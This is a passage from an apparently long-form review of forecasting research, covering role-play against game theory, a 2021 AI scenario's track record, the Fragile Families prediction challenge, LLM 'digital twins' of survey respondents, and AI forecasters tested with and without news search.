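| Iraq and Syria | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
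| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did no better on average than the students who used their own judgment, and barely better than chance. Game theorists with less than five years' experience were right more often than the others (38% against 29%), and spending more time on a conflict didn't help. Most people would have expected the game theorists to do better. When Green asked 77 academics, managers and others with an interest in conflicts to guess the results, the median guess was 50% correct for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

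The role-players did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. Their advantage grew when Green took the most common forecast for each conflict, which was correct in seven of the eight for the role-players and three for the game theorists. The most common forecast can be correct even when fewer than half of the individual forecasts are, as long as the wrong ones are spread over several options.

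The role-players forecast better than the game theorists, even though each role-player read the description of only one role and the game theorists received all of them. This is probably because someone working alone has to imagine how each side will react to the other's reactions, and easily loses track after a few steps. In a role-play, these reactions actually happen. Game theory often leaves several equilibria open, but people who have to reach a decision will settle on one, perhaps in much the same way as the original parties did.

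The students' success does not seem to come only from a tendency to compromise when they had nothing at stake, even if that suited some of the conflicts Green picked. It could explain their success with Iraq and Syria, where Syria did release more water. But 60% of the role-plays of the football dispute predicted a long strike, and the players did strike for most of the regular season. Role-playing was also more accurate than the judgment of people who study or manage conflicts for a living. According to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, such experts did no better than chance when they relied on their own judgment. They beat chance when they compared the case systematically with similar past conflicts, but the student role-players were still the most accurate.

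These experiments reflect poorly on game theorists as forecasters, but they are only a weak test of game theory. Green found no sign that the participants had built formal models. Ten of the experts who declined to take part wrote that game theory was the wrong tool for these problems or that they had too little information, and the game theorist Robert Wilson has said that it "does not offer any specific answers to any specific situation". Armstrong wrote in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* that he thought the first study, in which game theorists did slightly better than students, was biased in favor of the game theorists. He also compared game theorists to medical researchers who had developed drugs for half a century without testing whether they worked.

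The experiments don't show that local knowledge is unnecessary either. Green and others had already done the local research, in some cases by interviewing the people involved, and had summarized it in a few pages and a list of options. For most of the conflicts, they wrote the list after the outcome was known. Disguising the conflicts also prevented experts on Iraq from using what they knew about its leaders. Eight conflicts are a small sample, and only two of them, the artists' protest and the dispute over the Euphrates, involved a government making a political decision. Within these limits, people who had the main local facts predicted decisions better by acting out the conflicts than by analyzing them.

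### A scenario written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before the launch of ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about how AI would develop and affect society over five years. He explained his method in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He wrote down his best guess for the first year, asked what the obvious next step would be, and repeated this up to 2026. He tried to reason forward from existing technology and the trend toward larger models.

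He expected programs that predicted text to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves before answering, and then to work as agents, alone or in groups that he called bureaucracies. All of this happened at roughly the times he gave. He also called 2026 the year of the AI assistant. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 of his claims about the first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
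|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The evaluator, who spent only about an hour on the grading and worked mostly by intuition, thought the technical claims seemed more accurate than those about society. Nardo (2026) agrees in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Kokotajlo had expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate systems for different political and religious groups, including one built by a coalition of Christians, but neither prediction came true in the form he described. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and others, which predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories together by the middle of 2026, though several of them still compete independently.

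Kokotajlo suggests a reason for one of these mistakes. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using their moderation rules to favor the left. He assumed that this would continue, that AI would make it more effective, and that conservatives would leave for their own networks. Instead, the companies largely stopped, and some switched sides and supported Donald Trump. For technical progress he could follow a trend that had lasted for years, but this political trend depended on a few executives, who changed their minds.

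The division between technical hits and political misses has exceptions. Kokotajlo foresaw that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips to China, although he expected this in 2024 and it happened in 2022. He also made technical errors. He thought new chip factories would open sooner than they did, and he expected games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another, to be central to training AI agents. Propaganda is harder to measure than the size of a model, and Kokotajlo is unsure how wrong he was about it. People discuss this scenario because its predictions turned out well. Many others wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and a fair test would have chosen its forecasters before anyone knew the results.

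### Most forecasters misjudged AI itself

Kokotajlo's success with technology was unusual. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of events and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

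Todd did badly on some questions too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most, but the best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Todd blames his errors on setting his forecasts about halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and on misreading the scale. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, so the comparable rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

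Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which people forecast the best AI test scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was 20 points, on a cybersecurity test. Forecasters can also overestimate progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

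Politics is not always harder to predict than technology. Nardo argues that some people forecast AI well by taking steady trends seriously even when the conclusions sounded like science fiction. Most forecasters didn't do this, perhaps because assuming slow change had worked well for them on political questions. It also worked on economic questions, where most of them correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

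## Predicting individual people from general traits and from detailed records

Kokotajlo misjudged online politics partly because a few technology executives changed their minds. Many other political situations also depend on a few particular people. Someone who knew everything about Belgian public opinion would still have had to guess how King Philippe would respond to De Wever's resignation.

If general theory were enough, a forecaster could predict a person's choices from a few traits, such as age, education and party. If local knowledge matters, detailed records about that person should improve the predictions. Researchers have tested both ideas, though mostly on ordinary Americans rather than on kings or executives.

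### Grades, evictions and layoffs

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest test of this kind, the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used data from a study that has followed children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents at the child's birth and when the child was one, three, five and nine. They also questioned teachers, tested the children's vocabulary and visited their homes. This produced 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, though many entries were blank.

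The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit (perseverance and passion), the family's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the main caregiver took part in job training. The organizers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes they had not seen. Many of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions used advanced machine learning.

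Even the best predictions were poor, accounting for about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship (an R² of 0.2) and about 5% in the other four outcomes. About 6% of the families in the training data suffered an eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*. Giving every family a 6% chance of eviction yields an expected Brier score (mean squared error) of 0.056, and predictions with an R² of 0.05 would lower it only to about 0.054.

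Salganik and colleagues compared these results with those of a simple model that used four variables chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. This model did only slightly worse than the best of the 160 entries and better than many of the others. In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik doubted that "some magical 13,001st variable" would make a huge difference.

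The teams used widely varying methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The teams also tended to make poor predictions for the same children, those with unusually high or low grades. This suggests that they were limited mainly by the available facts rather than by their skill in using them.

The results are also awkward for social theory, because researchers had already published more than 750 articles using these data. Salganik and colleagues say that the theories may be poor, that prediction may be a bad measure of understanding, or that the theories may be correct but fail to explain why lives are so hard to predict. Sara McLanahan, one of the organizers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables.

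### What the surveys missed

To find out what had gone wrong, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. Grades ran from 1 to 4, and the interviews suggested three kinds of missing information:

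- Later events. A boy called Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had been working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother ended this, and his grades recovered.
- Facts that nobody recorded. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbor got the girl ready for school every morning. Her average was 3.75, compared with a prediction of 3.04.
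- Facts recorded too crudely. At nine, Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest of four options, to describe her relationship with her mother. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her average was 1.25, compared with a prediction of 2.71.

These are explanations after the fact. The person leading each interview didn't know the child's grades, which reduced the risk of leading questions, but the families knew how things had turned out. Other children with a neighbor like Lola's may have done badly. Lundberg and colleagues also found no small set of missing variables that would have greatly improved the predictions overall. Lola's neighbor and Charles's basement mattered to them, but few other children had either.

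Collecting more facts about each person can make predictions worse. A researcher who kept 1,000 of the variables and allowed every pair to interact would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from the 2,121 children in the training data. Extra facts reduce the lowest possible error, but a forecaster who can't learn how to use them may end up further above that minimum. Lundberg and colleagues saw no sign that any expert knows how to reduce the thousands of variables to a few that would predict accurately.

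### Whether better records would help

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) object to calling such outcomes unpredictable. The challenge showed that the outcomes were hard to predict from one set of facts, but they might be easier to predict from another. Some of the error comes from missing or badly measured information, some from imperfect models, and some perhaps from true randomness. Nobody can measure the random part directly, because any remaining error could be due to a fact that no one has thought to record.

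Yan and Rahal add that predictability depends on the question. It is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than how they will vote three elections from now, and easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when they will have one. The forecasts of Soviet decline were likewise more accurate about whether it would happen than about when.

They also point to richer records that have given better results, such as administrative data and children's essays about their lives. For example, *Large language models predict cognition and education* used AI models to analyze childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The predictions were about as good as those from genetic data or expert assessments, or better. Essays are an especially good source for predicting cognition and education because they directly show a child's vocabulary and reasoning, but they might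 be much less useful for predicting an eviction.

The logic of Yan and Rahal's argument is sound, but no failed prediction could refute it, since better data might always exist. A forecaster therefore can't use it to estimate how much learning more about a particular person would improve a prediction. To find that out, researchers have to collect the extra information and compare predictions made with and without it.

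### Simulations built from interviews

Language models have made such comparisons easier. A researcher gives the model a description of a real person, asks it to answer questions as that person would, and compares its answers with the person's own. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and views. They also took the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, twice, two weeks apart.

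The second round matters because people don't always repeat their answers. If a woman gives the same answer 80% of the time and a model matches 68% of her original answers, its normalized accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. The average in the original 2024 analysis was also 85%. Simulations given only demographic facts reached about 70%, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), so the interviews seemed to add about 15 points.

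Park and colleagues later repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added other methods for comparison. The last column below shows each accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
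| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Knowing demographic facts such as someone's age, race and party improved accuracy by only about one point over giving everybody the most common answer. The interview added nine more points. Together, the interview and survey answers closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the consistency with which people repeated their own answers. This is good evidence that detailed knowledge of individuals improves prediction, although three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations.

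The models didn't simply look up the answers. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, and estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. That inference needs both a detail about the person and general knowledge of how people live.

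The results were very different when participants played games for real money, including a prisoner's dilemma like the one described earlier. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations using demographic facts were off by 0.27 on average, and those using interviews and surveys by 0.29. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 two weeks later. The simulated players behaved too much like the self-interested actors of the simplest rational choice models, and the interviews didn't correct this.

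The simulations also exaggerated how much people respond to interventions. In five psychological experiments, the typical simulated effect was about five times as large as the real one even when the simulations used interviews and surveys, and about eight times as large when they used only demographic facts. The simulations did predict fairly well which of the five effects would be larger, but someone deciding whether a concession is worth making needs to know how large its effect would be.

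### Accurate twins that don't resemble anyone

Researchers at Columbia University built a similar set of simulations, called digital twins, from the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions. The twins predicted people's answers to held-out questions with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers when asked again. Tianyi Peng and colleagues later tested the same twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2 across these outcomes, where 1 would mean the two varied in perfect step and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

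Their paper, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), lists five distortions:

- The twins differed too little as individuals.
- They followed stereotypes.
- They represented some groups better than others.
- They had ideological biases.
- They were too rational.

AI "digital twins" of individual people predicted their own person's answers only slightly better than a generic chatbot persona did, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*. Columbia DAPLab, a laboratory involved in the project, reports that richer descriptions made the simulated answers more progressive. Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean in their simulations, so the progressive lean may depend on the model or the questions.

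Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested newer models and also found high accuracy but low correlation. Accuracy averaged 68% to 72% over 17 tasks, depending on the model, but most correlations for single questions were below 0.30. For about half of the tasks, the correlations were no better than a random baseline.

### The average-answer problem

A model can accurately predict a person's answers without any information about that person if most people give similar answers. Suppose three members of parliament rate four proposals from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for).

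| Proposal | Clara | David | Emma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise pensions with prices | 90 | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| Reduce the deficit | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Build a nuclear plant | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Abolish the monarchy | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

A model that predicts the average for everyone is off by 10 points on eight of the twelve answers and exactly right on the other four. Its average error is therefore 6.7 points, and its accuracy, measured as 100 minus the error, is 93. Across the four proposals, its predictions for Clara have a correlation of 0.99 with her actual answers. But it makes the same predictions for David and Emma, so it cannot help a party leader work out which of the three is most likely to rebel over the deficit.

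Suppose a second model rates everyone 15 points too low on the first two proposals and 15 points too high on the others. Its accuracy is only 85, but it puts the three members in the right order on every proposal and correctly identifies Clara as the least keen on reducing the deficit. The model with no information about individuals therefore gets the higher score on the usual accuracy measure.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) checked whether this could explain the published successes in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They compared existing predictions from four datasets with the average answer other people gave to the same question. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement. The scoring differs between rows, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

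| Data | Language model | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia twins in new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Columbia twins on the original questions | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| American election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science studies | 71.4 | 73.3 |

Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the language models every time. The comparison is a little unfair, because that average came from real answers to the same questions, while the models generally had to guess how people would answer on average. But it shows that a score in the seventies is no evidence that a model has captured anything specific to the individual.

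To measure how well the model predicted differences between individuals, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question from both the real and the predicted answers, then calculated how much of the remaining variation the predictions accounted for. For the Columbia twins in the new studies, the predictions accounted for 0.1% when the model had no description of the person, 2.2% when it had demographic facts and 4.4% when it had the full record. The full record therefore doubled the share accounted for with demographic facts, but more than 95% of the variation remained unexplained.

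People's inconsistency explains only some of the shortfall. The Columbia participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation around the average was stable. The twins captured about 5% of the variation on those questions. Only about a tenth of the stable variation came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The rest came from reactions to particular questions, such as a conservative's support for a wealth tax. A person's earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of this question-specific part, compared with about 10% for the language model.

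A statistical model that learned from other participants' answers got two to three times as much useful information from the same records as the language models did. Training the language models on human answers made the spread of the Columbia twins' predictions in the new studies more realistic, but it made their predictions of individuals worse.

### Details that bear on the question

*Item-Mean Surrogates* claims in its subtitle that richer personas "fail to deliver individual fidelity", which seems to contradict Park and colleagues. Park and colleagues also compared their simulations with the most common answer, and the interview-based simulations beat it by ten points. In a further check on 200 participants, simulations that used both interviews and surveys matched the real person 73% of the time and matched a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. Simulations that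 used only demographic facts were closer to the simulation with no personal information, matching it 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time.

The two projects used different models, but much of the difference in their results probably comes from how relevant the information about each person was to the questions. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion, work and family, which the interviews and the other survey questions had covered at length. In the data that Ahn and colleagues analyzed, the language model recovered 13.4% of the variation around the average on questions about government policies and 0.4% on the other questions, though people's individual reactions were about equally stable on both kinds of question. Zhang and Ma similarly found that facts chosen for their relevance to personality predicted personality almost as well as everything known about the person.

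More material of the same kind soon adds little to the accuracy of predictions. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A biographer who has spent years studying a prime minister may therefore predict his opinions only slightly better than a journalist who has talked to him for half an hour.

These results suggest that predicting individuals may require thick data, which in Geertz's sense describes what things mean to the people involved, but that such data is not enough. Without personal details, the simulations mostly returned the average answer or a stereotype. Even with personal details, they predicted choices with money at stake poorly and could not account for events that had yet to happen, such as a move to the basement. A two-hour interview also yields thinner data than a year of ethnographic fieldwork, and none of these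 studies tested whether that much fieldwork would lead to better predictions.

How much personal detail a political forecaster needs depends on whether many people or only a few decide the outcome. In an election with millions of voters, errors about individuals largely cancel out if they are unrelated, so a good estimate of the average is enough. If a model is wrong about people in general, its errors don't cancel out. Zhang and Ma found that in a vaccine problem where about 45% of people typically refuse, twins from the five models with reported figures had refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4%. A forecaster who used these twins to predict the reaction to a vaccine mandate would have badly underestimated the resistance, however many twins took part.

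When one person decides, prediction errors can't cancel out as they can across a group, and the average of everyone else may be a poor guide. Political leaders are also unusual people, and the Fragile Families models did worst on children far from the average. Leaders' statements about themselves are less trustworthy than those of paid survey participants, because leaders often gain by hiding what they will accept.

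But leaders leave long public records, and some have faced nearly the same decision before. The best predictor in the Columbia data was a person's own earlier answer to the same question. For the Belgian king, the closest equivalent would be how he had responded to earlier resignations, which could be more useful to a forecaster than a detailed account of his upbringing. A general whom the president has never ordered to fire on a crowd has no such record.

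## AI forecasters with and without current information

Park and colleagues measured how much an interview helped by giving it to some simulations and withholding it from others. Researchers can test forecasts of events in the same way. They can't remove last month's news from a country specialist's memory, but an AI model has no information about events after its training data end unless it can search or someone gives it documents. A forecast made without search or documents is called a closed-book forecast.

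### Level with the best human forecasters

By the second half of 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as the best people. Part of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a public ranking that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the gap between superforecasters and the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.41). However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it extrapolates from them, which becomes less reliable over time.

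People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus. An agent from Preseen, a company that de Neufville works with, came third in the spring of 2026. On 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest, and AI agents held five of the top ten places.

Metaculus runs a separate comparison called FutureEval. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points in the summer, so only the best bots have caught up as a team, and four of the professionals still beat every individual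 bot.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. Good Judgment objects that some of these questions are easy to answer from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also suspects that some AI systems mostly repeat the market prices they see. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none demonstrably did better.

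In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) treats parity on ordinary questions as settled but asks how well it will carry over to other kinds, such as conditional questions. An example is how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Someone planning an intervention needs answers to conditional questions.

Even if parity is real, it doesn't show that AI systems can deduce political events, because the leading systems look things up. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves recent text and discards what is old or irrelevant before several models make forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, which surveyed bot makers in the spring of 2026, advised them to work more on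 research than on reasoning. Superforecasters also look things up, so these contests compare machines and people who both have access to current news.

### Taking away search

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents research each question independently, and a supervising agent then runs further searches to settle their disagreements. The system matched superforecasters on an earlier version of ForecastBench. The researchers tested how much search contributed by running the system on the questions from prediction markets with and without search, and with and without the market price. The table shows the Brier scores.

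| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Market price hidden | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Market price shown | 0.103 | 0.075 |

When the market price was hidden from the system, search cut its error by about a quarter. But even without search, its error was far below the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. Many of these questions probably had fairly predictable answers, since the market price alone had an error of 0.096.

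In August 2025 Alur and colleagues also tested the system on markets that were still open, and search mattered much more. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, while the market price scored 0.111. Giving a 40% chance to every outcome that later happened would score about the same as the system did without search. Giving every question a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, so without search the system was confident in wrong forecasts.

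Outdated knowledge may explain part of the difference between the two tests. The training data of OpenAI's o3, the best off-the-shelf model the researchers tried, end in May 2024. The ForecastBench questions date from July 2024, so a model with a similar cutoff would have missed about two months of news. By August 2025, it would have missed more than a year. But the live sample is small, and a few confident mistakes could have raised the score a lot.

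### Why earlier tests found no benefit from search

Earlier researchers had found no evidence that search improved AI forecasts. In the original ForecastBench tests, the best AI forecaster didn't search, and adding search made forecasts less accurate. Alur and colleagues offer two explanations.

One explanation is that the searches were poor. In the earlier tests, a model typically wrote a few queries and had to forecast from the results without searching further. Alur and colleagues tested two search services on 498 ForecastBench questions. With the weaker service, the score barely improved, from 0.123 without search to 0.122. With the better service and freedom to search again after reading the results, it improved to 0.114.

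The other explanation is that the models could see the market price. On 27 June 2025 Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, and the market's probability of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%. A model that sees such a price benefits from the announcement without having read it. In the table above, showing the price to the system without search improves its score by 0.013, which is 42% of the 0.031 improvement from search when the price is hidden. A test in which every model sees the price therefore compares models that get the news only through the price with models that also get some of the articles. The best AI forecaster in the original tests did worse than it would have done by repeating the price. It scored 0.109 on the market questions, and the price would have scored 0.096.

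A later test shows that a restricted search can add little to a model's forecasts. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the market prices hidden. The models could search for evidence from before a cutoff date, but only three times per question, and strict filters removed any page that might reveal the outcome. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 (lower is better) and three other leading models did worse, while the crowd scored 0.189. When the models could see the price, their scores moved close to the crowd's.

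In one example, a small model the team had trained had to predict, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filters blocked the pages it tried to open, and one of its searches returned an August 2024 article about the coming American election. The model's notes listed what Trump might do "if elected 2024" as an open question. It gave a probability of 20%, and the question resolved as no, so the forecast received an excellent score of 0.04 even though the model was relying on information almost two years old.

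News can also mislead AI forecasters. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models up to ten news excerpts per question, with 25 questions in each of six categories. Averaged over the models, accuracy on politics hardly changed, from 67% without news to 68% with it, and accuracy on geopolitics fell from 85% to 80%. One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. A model correctly answered no without news, but answered yes after reading headlines that called such an increase likely. One different answer changes a model's accuracy in a category by four points, so these results don't prove that news was useless or harmful. They do suggest that a model given ten news excerpts can still lack the facts it needs.

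### Forecasts from background knowledge alone

Later experiments controlled the evidence more carefully. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) took 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026. Every two days they looked for evidence using four commercial search services and saved the results. After the outcomes were known, different models could make forecasts from the same saved evidence, all of which predated the event.

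In the closed-book condition, the models received only the question and an instruction to rely on it and on "your general background knowledge". The table compares their Brier scores in this condition with their scores when they used saved evidence from Tavily, one of the services.

| Forecaster | Closed-book | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
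| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.266 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| Market price | | 0.176 |

Always answering 50% earns a score of 0.25. No model beat that score without evidence, but all of them did when given evidence, although Claude Sonnet 5 only barely. None matched the market. The disclosed training cutoffs were in the first months of 2026, so a model without evidence was missing roughly half a year of news.

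Background knowledge may still have had some value for these questions, despite the poor closed-book scores. Missing information alone can't push a perfect reasoner's expected score above 0.25, so the closed-book scores are also evidence of faulty reasoning, mainly overconfidence. A model that accurately judged its own uncertainty would have scored 0.25 or a little better, but we can't determine from these results how much better.

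The evidence probably helped both by supplying facts and by correcting overconfidence. Gemini improved by 0.082, but the first 0.050 only brought it level with a forecaster who always says 50%. Most of DeepSeek's improvement was above that baseline. Among the four models in the main comparison, the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini and GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Missing facts and misread facts

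Tao and colleagues also examined why the models trailed the market, using 111 cases in which the models' error was much larger than the market's. For each case, they gave Gemini the outcome and had it look for a fact that would have improved the forecast, then check whether that fact was in the models' input. By this measure, public facts missing from the input accounted for nearly three times as much lost accuracy as facts the models had misread.

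Three models misread the evidence on a question about whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. It showed that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the answer could be yes only if traffic reached that maximum. The models gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market gave 6%. Better reasoning would have been enough for a better forecast, because the models had all the facts they needed.

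Better reasoning from the same evidence wouldn't have closed most of the gap. Often another search service had returned the missing fact, or nobody had searched for it. Some useful information was hard to find in ordinary text. For one music album, every search service returned predictions of at most 46,000 units in the first week, but traders put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album opened with 61,000. Someone in the market presumably had sales or streaming data, which is close to what Hayek meant by knowledge of particular circumstances.

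The comparison between services supports the diagnosis. Giving Gemini evidence from a different service changed its score by up to 0.043, whereas the scores of the four models in the main comparison differed by only 0.027 when given the same evidence. However, all four models were fairly capable, and including a much weaker one would have made the differences in reasoning look larger.

The threefold difference between errors from missing facts and errors from misread facts is less certain than it sounds. An AI judge with access to the outcome can nearly always find some fact that pointed to it. This would inflate the share of errors it attributes to missing facts.

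More evidence didn't always help with a particular question either. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.133 when the evidence pointed toward the actual outcome and 0.387 when it pointed the other way. Before Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, set its interest rate in September, all four models wrote notes that stressed softer inflation and gradually lowered their probability of a rate increase. The market's probability rose, and the bank raised its rate. The models had local data, but not the weight the bank would give each figure.

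### News that arrives day by day

Politics makes up a larger part of *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 330 questions based on Al Jazeera articles from the first three months of 2026. About 28% of the questions concerned international politics and diplomacy, 24% conflict and war, and 6% American politics. Most of the rest were about sports and crime. The models had to generate the possible answers themselves. For example, one question was who would be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister, and the answer was Balendra Shah.

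The simulation began on 24 December 2025. A model could search about 7 million news articles published before that date, and each simulated day added new ones. It could change each forecast until the day before the answer became known. Goel and colleagues ran the best model, GPT 5.5, under three conditions and counted how often the answer it considered most likely was correct.

| Condition | Correct answers |
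|---|---|
| No news after 24 December | 17.9% |
| New articles every day | 24.8% |
| Separate forecast of each question, one day before the answer | 31.2% |

Of 330 questions, these percentages correspond to about 59, 82 and 103 correct answers. Daily news raised accuracy by seven points, a relative gain of more than a third. Without daily news, the model could still read years of reporting about Nepal, so it was far from deducing answers from first principles. The seven points measure only how much the latest news helps a forecaster who already has plenty of other local data.

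The further rise to 31.2% came from better use of the same news, which the model could access by the day before the answer in both of the last two conditions. In the simulation, it had to keep track of hundreds of questions for three months, decide which ones to update, and move away from its own earlier forecasts. It used the articles better when it considered one question at a time. Finding and using information well therefore raised accuracy here about as much as the new information itself. When GPT 5.5 made a single search with the question's title instead of choosing its own searches, its accuracy fell by about half.

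Goel and colleagues also varied GPT 5.5's reasoning effort. Accuracy improved as they raised the effort from the lowest setting to "high", but the highest setting brought no further gain. Higher accuracy was still possible, because the model got many more questions right when it considered them separately. The improvement at the lower settings can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the model also searched more at higher effort.

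On a few questions with matching prediction markets, GPT 5.5 sometimes moved ahead of the market, as it did on the second round of Portugal's presidential election. It did much worse on the British parliamentary election in Gorton and Denton. Its forecasts about Nepal's prime minister followed the market's sensibly but with a delay, partly because its articles didn't include social media posts. The traders heard the news sooner, though they may have known no more theory than the model did.

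### How the choice of questions affects the result

These experiments probably exaggerate how much political forecasting in general depends on recent information. Of the 150 questions in ForecastGym, 109 were about sports and culture. General theories of human behavior are little help in predicting the score of a football match or a film's reviews, so failure on such questions is weak evidence about forecasting coalitions and wars. All the questions also closed within two weeks, and the latest events matter most in such short-term forecasts.

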